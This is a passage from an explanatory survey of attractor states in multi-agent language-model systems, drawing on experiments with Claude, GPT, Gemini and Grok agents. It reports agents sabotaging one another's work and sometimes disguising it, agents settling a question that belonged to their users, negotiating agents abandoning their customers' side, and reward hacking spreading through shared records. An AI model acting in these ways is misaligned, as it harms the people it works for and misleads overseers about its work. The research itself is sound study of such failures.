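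Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a related result by Wang and colleagues. When a model paraphrases a text and then repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the text settles into a cycle of two alternating versions. Courtesy can't explain this cycle, because the model has no conversation partner. The cycle requires only a model that favours some wordings and a set-up that feeds its output back to it.

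### What happened in later Claude models

The Mythos Preview card, published in April 2026, compares several generations of Claude in the same set-up. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, with different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

The topics varied by model. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Half of Mythos Preview's were mainly about uncertainty, usually the model's uncertainty about its own experience.

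The endings changed too. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32 per cent of its conversations in bliss, but models from the 4.5 generation onwards never did. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly finished by exchanging single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop talking.

The set-up was the same for all the models, so the differences must come from the models themselves. But whether bliss disappeared depends partly on how Anthropic defined it. The 2026 card describes capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas the 2025 card also included meditative silence. Similar but quieter states still seem to occur. In a debate that Ko and Geiping set up between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, messages near the end included "Stillness shared" and "A moment of quiet appreciation".

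### Different models, different endings

In February 2026, a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, ran the same kind of test on models from several companies. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The researcher used five opening prompts, each inviting the models to talk about whatever they liked.

Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way with all five openings, but the endings differed between models. GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and checklists and kept issuing new versions of them. Grok 4.1 Fast ended up writing strings of invented words. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned its own honesty, brought the conversation to a close and then exchanged blank messages with its copy.

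The researcher then tried to break GPT-5.2's habit by setting a topic, forbidding the habit, or doing both. The prohibition was a system prompt with nine rules against designing systems, numbering versions, writing code and similar behaviour.

| System prompt | Opening | How the conversation went |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Open-ended | Endless refinement of plans and frameworks |
| Helpful assistant | Climbing | Advice on climbing, then one line about gym grades repeated word for word |
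| Nine prohibitions | Open-ended | Normal talk, then a step-by-step decision system by turn 22 |
| Nine prohibitions | Climbing | Detailed talk about climbing technique to the end |

Neither change was enough on its own, but the two together kept the conversation on its subject. Three runs gave similar results. GPT-5.2 therefore does not always fall into the loop. Its style was harder to remove. Even in the last case, the copies analysed slips and grips as chains of causes, much as they had analysed plans. A climber who read the transcript thought it sounded like two people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it.

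The researcher also told one copy to play a human user, which might have made the exchange more like the conversations chatbots usually have. With Grok, a question about spreadsheets turned into frenzied messages in capital letters about fantasy football, video games and beer. With Claude, the copies got stuck in a long, affectionate farewell, in which the supposed user described closing a laptop. This is weak evidence about real users, because a model that imitates one still has the same policy as the other copy, whereas a person would probably have changed the subject or left.

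Pairing two different models produced new content but no escape. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Claude then pointed out that they were repeating themselves and suggested that they stop. Grok agreed, and the two went on swapping a wave emoji. A reader who compressed the transcripts found that those of mixed pairs shrank three- to fourfold and most of the others at least ninefold, a sign that mixed pairs repeat themselves less. (The files may have differed in length, which also affects the ratio.)

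### Objections from readers

Other readers questioned whether the set-up had caused some of the endings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been human all along. A reader noticed that this message began with the label that marks the user's turn in Claude's chat format, so the model may have continued the text as if a user were about to speak. The researcher had seen the claim only once and agreed that this explanation was plausible.

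The same reader pointed out that the other copy had replied with a question, so the conversation would have continued if the run had not ended at 30 turns. On this view, the claim to be human was a brief error that happened to come near the cut-off. The four-robot simulation that stopped at 2.5 seconds had the same weakness. The objection is weaker when a conversation ends in word-for-word repetition, because a model that has copied the last few messages exactly will probably copy the next one.

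The reader also suspected that the Opus 4.5 runs had used a different system prompt, because both copies seemed to know immediately that they were talking to another AI. The researcher's reply didn't confirm or rule this out. If the reader is right, the Opus 4.5 runs differed from the other models' runs in system prompt as well as model.

Another reader thought the openings sounded faintly like hippie talk and might have encouraged the spiritual endings. GPT-5.2 received the same openings and produced paperwork, so the openings alone can't have determined the ending, but they may have helped bring out a tendency Claude already had.

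### The same model at different stages of training

The developers of OLMo, an open model, publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at various points in its training. The MATS researcher ran the same experiment on these checkpoints, with five conversations for each.

After pretraining on large amounts of text, OLMo is trained in several further stages. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. After 1,000 steps of this stage, the copies exchanged a list of assurances followed by a lengthening chain of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations ended up in two-turn loops in which the copies repeated the same courteous paragraphs word for word.

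In the next stage, the model learns to prefer the better of two answers. At this stage, programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward replaced the loops of empty courtesies. Early checkpoints from the last stage, reinforcement learning, produced the richest conversations, about physics, gene editing and a deep-sea squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had collapsed into short, meditative messages such as "Always this. We wait." The finished models had no single typical ending, though some of their conversations still got stuck in farewells.

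This is the closest thing to an ablation test of training in these experiments, because the openings stayed the same while the training changed. It shows that training can create a loop, remove it and bring back a different one, but not which part of a stage is responsible, since each stage builds on the one before. The checkpoints also come from two versions of OLMo 3, one of which normally reasons before it answers. With five conversations each, the difference between none and five is convincing, but one between two and four is not.

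The researcher suggested that a long conversation becomes so unlike a model's training examples that the model falls back on the habits it had as a raw text predictor, before fine-tuning. This fits the crude repetition early in fine-tuning but seems incomplete, because looping should then fade steadily as training continues. Verbatim looping was worst in the middle of fine-tuning, and the meditative loops appeared near the end of reinforcement learning.

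### Who pulls whom

Ko and Geiping tested mixed pairs more systematically. They gave pairs of chatbots 20 debate topics, from school uniforms to the death penalty. In the prompts, they told one chatbot that it believed the case in favour and the other that it believed the case against. After 20 turns, they compared debates between copies of one model, which they call self-play, with debates between different models from a set of seven.

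To compare replies, they used a program that turns each one into 384 numbers, so that similar replies get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic and treated the resulting numbers for a model's last reply as its end point.

Their main evidence that each model has its own end region is a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between the end points of models $A$ and $B$ by the spread of $A$'s own end points, $W_A$. They report scores from 1.50 to 4.08 for the nearest rival of each model, and read any value above 1 as separation. But if $D$ is the distance between the two models' average end points, the score equals

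$$\frac{D^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{D^2 + W_B}{W_A}.$$

This is always above 1, even if the regions coincide. Two models with the same average and the same spread would score 2.

Other checks give better support. When Ko and Geiping grouped end points by model, the separation between groups was weak (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1) but stronger than chance would produce. The score for grouping by topic was slightly negative. Models also separated when both chatbots had the neutral role of discussant, and selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them three times. So the end points depend partly on the model, but the regions are broad. Across the 20 topics, Gemini Flash's replies were 40 per cent less spread out at the end than at the start. Those of Claude Haiku, Grok, Nemotron and GPT-4.1 nano were 31 to 51 per cent more spread out, which would be unexpected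 if each model were heading for a single resting state. Ko and Geiping did not test whether a conversation pushed out of its region would return, so the term they often use, "attractor-like", is about right.

In mixed debates, they measured how far each model moved towards its partner. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the self-play end points for a topic and $m_A$ is where $A$ ends up when it debates $B$, the pull on $A$ is

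$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that $A$ did not move towards its partner, and 1 means that it moved all the way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Haiku moved Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash about 0.5 further than they moved it. It moved Qwen 3.5 only 0.04 further, which is within the margin of error.

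The warmth rule can produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose each of model A's replies has a warmth of 5 plus half the warmth of the message before, and each of model B's has nine tenths of the warmth of the message before. In self-play, A settles at 10 and B at 0. When they talk to each other, A settles at 9.1 and B at 8.2, so A has moved 9 per cent of the way towards B's self-play level, and B has moved 82 per cent of the way towards A's. Neither policy has changed, but both models end up near A's self-play level because A responds less to its partner than B does.

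Some of the measured pull may be an artefact. Suppose one self-play debate ends 3 units to the side of A's usual end point, and B's end point lies 4 units straight ahead of the usual one. A second self-play debate that ended at the usual point would have a measured pull of $9/25 = 0.36$ relative to the first, although B took no part in it. Ko and Geiping corrected for this kind of effect when measuring movement in other directions, but not when measuring the pull.

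The artefact is larger for models whose end points vary more. GPT-4.1 nano had the most scattered end points of the seven and debated only one other model, so the evidence that it is the easiest to move is weak. The evidence for Haiku is stronger, because its end points were more scattered than those of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and the artefact should therefore have made it look easier to move than those two models.

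The models picked up habits from each other during the debates. Ko and Geiping had another model score every message for features such as agreement and flattery. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do the same. A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite turned into an exchange of compliments with hardly any argument left.

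Across the debates as a whole, average agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prompts had put the chatbots on opposite sides. Today's chatbots therefore seem to share a tendency to drift towards agreement in long exchanges, but whether this takes the form of compliments, slogans or remarks about the debate depends on the model and its partner. Agreement in tone did not always mean a change of position. Grok reported an extreme stance throughout, while GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it.

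### Agents that forget whose side they are on

Ending in compliments may matter more when chatbots negotiate for people than when they debate. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 conversations in which one agent acted for a customer and another for a seller. The agents discussed booking a hotel room, buying a car or arranging supplies for a business. Each had private instructions and was supposed to get the best result for its side.

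The researchers looked for what they call echoing, where an agent abandons its role and begins to talk like its partner. In one example, the customer's agent proposed a room package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it. The researchers used a language model to judge each transcript, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91 per cent of the cases the reviewers checked.

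The rate ranged from about 5 to 70 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two thirds of its conversations in all three settings, and GPT-5 in no more than a tenth. Other models' rates varied widely between settings. GPT-4o's rate was 58 per cent when buying a car, 25 per cent when booking a hotel and 17 per cent when arranging supplies.

Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 33 per cent of conversations, compared with 38 per cent for those that didn't, and the amount of reasoning had almost no effect. Explicitly telling models to represent only the customer's interests helped some of them but did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations whichever prompt it had.

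Changing the message format worked better. When every reply had to include a separate field stating the agent's role, the rate fell to 9 per cent. This test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so comparing that figure with the overall average of about a third overstates the improvement. The model was the same and only its environment changed, so a change of set-up can suppress a failure that reasoning does not.

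Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the voice of a business. But they tried 22 model settings as customers and only three as sellers, so the difference may partly reflect which models played which role. Swapping the roles within each pair would distinguish between the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether echoing is an attractor. It began at around turn 7 or 8 on average, and the conversations usually ended within ten turns. The judge recorded only the first message that broke the role, so an agent that slipped once and recovered would count the same as one that kept speaking for the other side. Researchers could test whether agents return to the borrowed role by running longer conversations, or by reminding agents of their assigned role and then stopping the reminders.

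### When a loop does harm

Two chatbots that swap emoji with no task waste computing time and little else. The model and its training largely determine what such a loop looks like, but the set-up often determines whether it starts, and the simplest remedies are changes to the set-up. Claude Opus 4 did not reach the bliss state in a typical conversation that it was able to end, and GPT-5.2 did not fall into its loop when it had both a subject and a set of rules.

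A model's ability to recognise the loop is a less reliable safeguard. Claude told Grok that they were stuck, but the two carried on. In one of Ko and Geiping's debates, about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether it and Gemini had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised the insight, and the debate became more abstract. Copies of Mythos Preview could explain at length that they were failing to stop.

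Whether drift does harm depends on the task it interrupts. When Claude Opus 4 drifted from a criminal plan into Buddhist verse, it left the plan unfinished, which was probably a good outcome. If a user had asked for a working program, the same drift would have left that unfinished too. Drift towards agreement does more damage when a user sets up a debate to find the weak points in a proposal, because the user may mistake two chatbots' shared habit of agreeing for evidence that the proposal is sound.

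Echoing is harder to notice than a verbatim loop because the conversation still ends normally. About 93 per cent of the negotiations closed with a deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those. A company that counted completed bookings would have recorded all the echoing agents as successes. The study gives no average for customers' losses from echoing, so the extent of the harm is unknown. To measure it, a company would have to compare the terms of each deal with what the customer had asked for.

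## AI agents that share a server, a task or a decision

Working agents often share servers, files and decisions, so a bad group state can leave their users' jobs undone. In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which groups of agents, all copies of one Claude model, worked side by side. Some groups flooded a job queue, some fought over a server, and some discussed a decision and then voted for the worse option. Part of the trouble may come from identical agents all making the same choice.

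### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon started background programs that sent requests for the system to take their jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents' local rule was to get their own jobs through, and sending requests often can help with that. Suppose ten agents each send 30 requests a second, and the system picks its next job at random from the requests. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent slows down to 15 requests a second, its share falls to about 5 per cent, and if it speeds up to 60, its share rises to about 18 per cent. If all ten slowed down to one request a second, each would still get a tenth of the slots, with a thirtieth of the traffic. No agent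 gains by slowing down alone, so the flood of requests could well be an attractor. Unlike the retry loops in cloud services, it wouldn't need a surge in demand to start it.

Anthropic did not report a test of this. Researchers could cap every agent's rate for a few minutes, lift the cap and see whether the rate climbs again. Anthropic also did not report a comparison run with fewer agents or with a forum where agents could agree on a limit, so it is unclear how many more jobs a group with a lower rate would have completed.

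*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar problem with four agents that have spare electricity by day and need it at night. Each agent's goal was to keep its own supply going, and none was instructed to protect their shared reserve. They drew the reserve down below a level that the same environment could have sustained, which left less electricity for all of them later. The queue experiment has no such comparison with a sustainable level.

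### Nine agents and eight places

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested how identical agents share two servers. Server A could take six jobs in a round and server B could take two. Server A had just recovered from a fault, and although the official status report still listed it as down, every agent saw a record of a successful request there. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the servers complete

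$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

jobs. Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight. But in all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, all nine chose A, so six jobs got through and B stood idle.

Identical prompts and the same policy were enough to make the agents all choose A. They could not have been copying one another, because none could see the others' choices. With the other eight on A, each agent had a two-in-three chance of a place there, but would have been certain of one on B. The agents had not been told how many jobs remained, but when Ezaki and colleagues showed Haiku the number, it still chose A every time.

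Identical agents can share well if they choose at random. If each picks A with probability 0.74, they complete 7.4 jobs on average. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) likewise argues that agents can safely share any limited resource by following the same random rule, but that they make the same choices if they reason similarly about a shared history. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) notes that language models are also poor at choosing randomly.

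Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
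| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns cover the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Sol agents chose A about equally often in both, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. But with different numbers, the choices of B were spread across the groups instead of concentrated in a few. The result depended on which prompts were grouped together rather than on any single prompt, much as a high price depended on which pricing programs were combined.

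For Haiku, the policy kept the agents together whatever number they saw. Whether this cost anything depended on the environment. With $n$ jobs waiting, $h$ rounds left and servers that can take $a$ and $b$ jobs a round, a group that always chooses A loses

$$\min\{n,\,h(a+b)\} - \min\{n,\,ha\}$$

jobs that it could have completed. This is $8-6=2$ in the main experiment, but zero with six jobs instead of nine, or with two rounds instead of one. Haiku agents chose A in all these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly.

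Nine agents that choose once and finish have no state to return to, so their choice isn't an attractor in the strict sense. A longer version with 16 GPT-6 Luna agents and no fault comes closer to one. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 went to A, the ten that missed out all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. Each agent used the counts to avoid a crowd, so they all moved together. When the researchers hid the counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again and the group finished sooner.

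### The same idea, thirty times

Agents also make matching choices when they have far more than two options. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could talk to each other and build anything impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

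In February 2026, Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* reported on a project in which agents wasted effort by duplicating one another's work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write the compiler. According to Anthropic's account, the work divided easily while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The agents were the same in both stages, so whether their similarity did harm depended on whether the task could be divided.

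Carlini also had each agent run a different small random sample of the tests, and together the agents still covered all the files. Like the private numbers, this gives identical agents different inputs.

Mixing models is a less reliable remedy. In the group guessing task of *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), agents of the same type often made nearly identical guesses. Mixed groups varied more but performed no better, because the agents did not use their differences to complement one another. Variety alone may also not help if the agents divide the work badly. In the two-server test without private numbers, nearly every Gemini group used both servers but sent too many jobs to the smaller one, and completed fewer jobs than the groups that all chose A.

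### What a shared forum changes

Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on common practices might prevent floods like the one in the job queue, but its evidence on forums comes from other tasks. In one, 45 agents with a forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, while a comparison group searched separately in areas the researchers had assigned. With Claude Mythos Preview, the forum group found 266 flaws and the comparison group found 21. But the forum group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the assigned areas. Within those areas, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

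The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws. Agents with the forum built tools and specialised, so they did not all search the same way. But the groups differed in both access to the forum and freedom to search anywhere, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference in results.

A forum was not enough to coordinate agents whose work depended on one another's. In the game-building experiment, 80 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposed changes to the code, and 80 copies of Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Newer models merged most of their changes, but the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

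### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The shared-server experiment gave the agents conflicting tasks. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own machine, and a fourth machine ran a program written in Python. Anthropic told one copy to convert this program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others.

The three agents each followed the same local rule, to finish the conversion and clear away obstacles, and each became an obstacle to the other two. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately blocking them. Copies of every model tested sabotaged the other agents' work, and some disguised what they were doing.

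Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent stopped taking part.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

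The unsettled runs resemble a livelock because the agents repeatedly undo one another's work. A lockout looks more final because the losers can no longer act, but the winner can still choose to end it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. If those runs had ended an hour earlier, Anthropic might have counted them as settled by force.

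All the models faced the same set-up, so the differences in how the conflict ended come from their policies. The conflict itself came from the instructions, because one program can't be replaced by versions in three languages at once. At least two users would have been disappointed whatever the agents did. Anthropic reports no runs in which the instructions were compatible or the agents knew about each other from the start. Without such runs, it is hard to say how much of the sabotage came from the contradiction and how much from the agents not knowing about it.

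A truce was not always what the users wanted either. In many runs the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent proposed it expecting to win, and the losers gave up the conversions their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents had settled a question that was up to the users. It also notes that the researchers set up the conflict and gave the agents the administrator access that made the sabotage possible, so the results can't show how often such fights occur in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but gives no details.

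### Four agents that have the answer between them

In the divided-information task, four agents whose goals don't conflict choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favour the wrong option, but each agent also has information that the others don't, and together these private facts favour the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Suppose four agents share seven facts, five for candidate A and two for candidate B, and each agent also has a different private fact in favour of B. If all facts count equally, each agent sees five for A and three for B, and prefers A. Pooling all the facts gives five for A and six for B, so the group is wrong to prefer A even though each agent weighed its own evidence correctly.

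Discussion may not solve this, because shared facts are more likely to come up than private ones. If each of the four agents mentions one of its eight facts at random, a particular shared fact has a 41 per cent chance of coming up, because any of them could mention it. A particular private fact has a 12.5 per cent chance. What the agents hear is therefore more likely to confirm their first preference. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many human experiments in which groups also talked much more about facts that everyone knew than about facts that only one member knew.

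Anthropic ran the task 400 times per model. After discussion, a majority of the agents in the group chose the right option in about 85 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Four agents that voted by tossing separate coins would give the right option a majority in 31 per cent of runs, because a tie is not a majority. Of the lower scores, 17 per cent is clearly worse than that, so the shared facts must have pulled those groups towards the wrong option. The score of 36 per cent could reflect a similar pull or just a failure to agree.

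The comparison with a single agent shows that the facts were sufficient and the models could interpret them, but it changes both the number of agents and the division of the facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also tests groups in which every member has all the facts. Human groups in that condition were right 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it when the facts were divided. GPT-4.1 agents also did well when they all had every fact. So the division of information causes the failure, given how these agents discuss. The 85 per cent for Mythos 5 shows that a different policy can overcome most of this effect in the same environment.

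Anthropic's task ended with a vote, so it doesn't show whether the wrong consensus was stable. Researchers could test this by stating one of the private facts after the agents had agreed and seeing whether any changed their minds. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran repeated discussions led by a moderator agent. The majority's view prevailed even when the moderator had started against it, which suggests a wide basin of attraction around the majority's opinion, at least in their set-up.

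### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The agents in the cases above mostly followed their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that break an explicit rule. Reward hacking means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents from six commercial models.

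Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore fail the test honestly, report it, or cheat by returning whatever answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. This record was empty in the first round, but 33 per cent of team members still cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, rather than to the presence of teammates. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated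 with that sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

After that, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of teammates' work, because teams whose records stayed honest may have had problems on which cheating was harder. Vaid controlled the record directly in a later experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison.

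| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A rough calculation with the GPT-4.1 figures shows how this could create an attractor. Suppose a team of four works for many rounds, and each agent cheats independently at these rates. After an honest round, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the next is $1-0.91^4$, or 31 per cent. After a round in which all four cheat, each sees three accepted cheats, and the chance that all of them return to honest work is $0.06^4$, about 1 in 77,000. A team that started honest would therefore soon see some cheating, and once all four cheated, they would hardly ever all return to honest work. Vaid's live teams worked for only three rounds, so this remains a prediction.

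The outcome also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking of models may differ in other settings, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Why rejecting the cheat is not enough

An accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method. Vaid separated the two by changing the label and leaving the code unchanged. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The method was still in the record to copy, though, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats cheated themselves.

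The effect could also outlast its cause, a pattern known as hysteresis. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated there, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose record had been empty from the start. This persistence depended on the agent's memory of the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the baseline.

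To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours in later rounds, so the planted records are better evidence of cause. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task. The planted cheater never stopped, so the experiment does not show whether the others would have continued without it.

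Unlike the agents in the other cases, which were locally correct, these agents broke a rule in their own instructions, and a reviewer that read one submission at a time could catch nearly all of them. But as in the other cases, tests of the model alone were a poor guide to its behaviour in a team. Nearly all the agents cheated in a team, compared with 7 per cent of those working alone.

How well the remedies worked depended heavily on timing. When a record without labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

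A Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents went similarly. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a shared library to which the platform automatically added every proof its checker accepted. After one agent found a flaw in the checker, others searching the library for good techniques found false proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to remove the proofs.

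Shared message boards can also spread cheating, though the evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. In a case Anderson describes, unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a board, but agents were unlikely to find that board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

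## Finding an attractor in a trace and testing its cause

An engineer who suspects an unintended attractor usually starts with a trace in which the group of agents seems stuck. They then have to check whether and how often the group settles into that state. After that, controlled changes to the agents and their surroundings can show what keeps the group in that state.

### Choosing what counts as a state

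Whether a trace repeats depends on which variables the engineer records. If there are too few, two different situations can look identical but lead to different next steps. Recording unnecessary variables, such as a clock or a message counter, can make every moment unique, so that the trace never repeats. The engineer has recorded enough when knowing more of the past no longer improves a prediction of the next step.

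An obvious choice of variable can leave out something that affects the outcome. Valentini and Hamann (2015) found this with simulated locusts in *Time-variant feedback processes in collective decision-making systems*. The locusts move round a ring and tend to copy their neighbours' direction, and the obvious variable is the number moving left. But even among moments with exactly 25 locusts moving left and 16 moving right, locusts moving in the same direction were more clustered late in a run than early on. As locusts came to have more neighbours, the swarm became more likely to lock into one direction. Valentini and Hamann therefore added the average number of neighbours to the state.

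For agents built on language models, the state includes everything that will appear in their next prompts, such as notes, shared files and earlier messages.

### Looking for repeats

If the agents make no random choices and the number of possible states is finite, as with the frozen pricing programs, a script can store each state as it occurs and stop at the first repeat. If the states are A, B, C, D, E and then C again, the group will go through C, D and E forever. The repeat proves this only if the record contains the whole state.

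Positions and other continuous quantities almost never repeat exactly, so *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (Datseris and Wagemakers, 2021) divides the space of possible states into small cells and looks for returns to the same cells. The program marks every cell that a run visits. After the run lands in marked cells about 100 times in a row, the program registers an attractor and follows the run for about 100 more steps to map it. It then tries other starting states and assigns each one to the attractor its run reaches.

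The method works without a guess about how many attractors exist or where they are, but it depends on the grid. In one model with three attractors, a grid with fewer than 100 points per dimension would have merged two of them. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) suggests using finer cells where attractors lie close together. Memory also limits the grid, since five robots on a floor have ten coordinates, and 21 grid points for each coordinate would make about 17 trillion cells. The time steps must also be long enough for the run to move between cells, or a slow run will look like one that keeps returning.

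If chance plays a part, one state can lead to several others. The engineer can count transitions over many runs and draw a graph with an arrow for each one that occurred. A set of states that no arrow leaves is a candidate attractor. (For the naming game, researchers could build such a description directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to each word.)

The set may still have an exit that no run took. If the system has spent 300 steps in the set without leaving, its chance of leaving could still be 1 per cent a step, which would make the average stay 100 steps. Valentini and Hamann point out that a noisy swarm always has some chance of switching between its locked-in states. For such systems, reporting the typical length of stay is more useful than calling the set closed.

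### When the trace is text

Chatbots can repeat themselves without using exactly the same sentences. File compression can help detect this and takes little computation. If a late stretch of a conversation compresses much more than an early stretch of the same length, the late stretch is probably repetitive. Compression can miss a loop in which the agents keep rephrasing one point. An embedding model, the kind of program Ko and Geiping used to turn replies into numbers, is more likely to catch it. But messages can sound alike while the agents still disagree, as happened in debates involving Grok.

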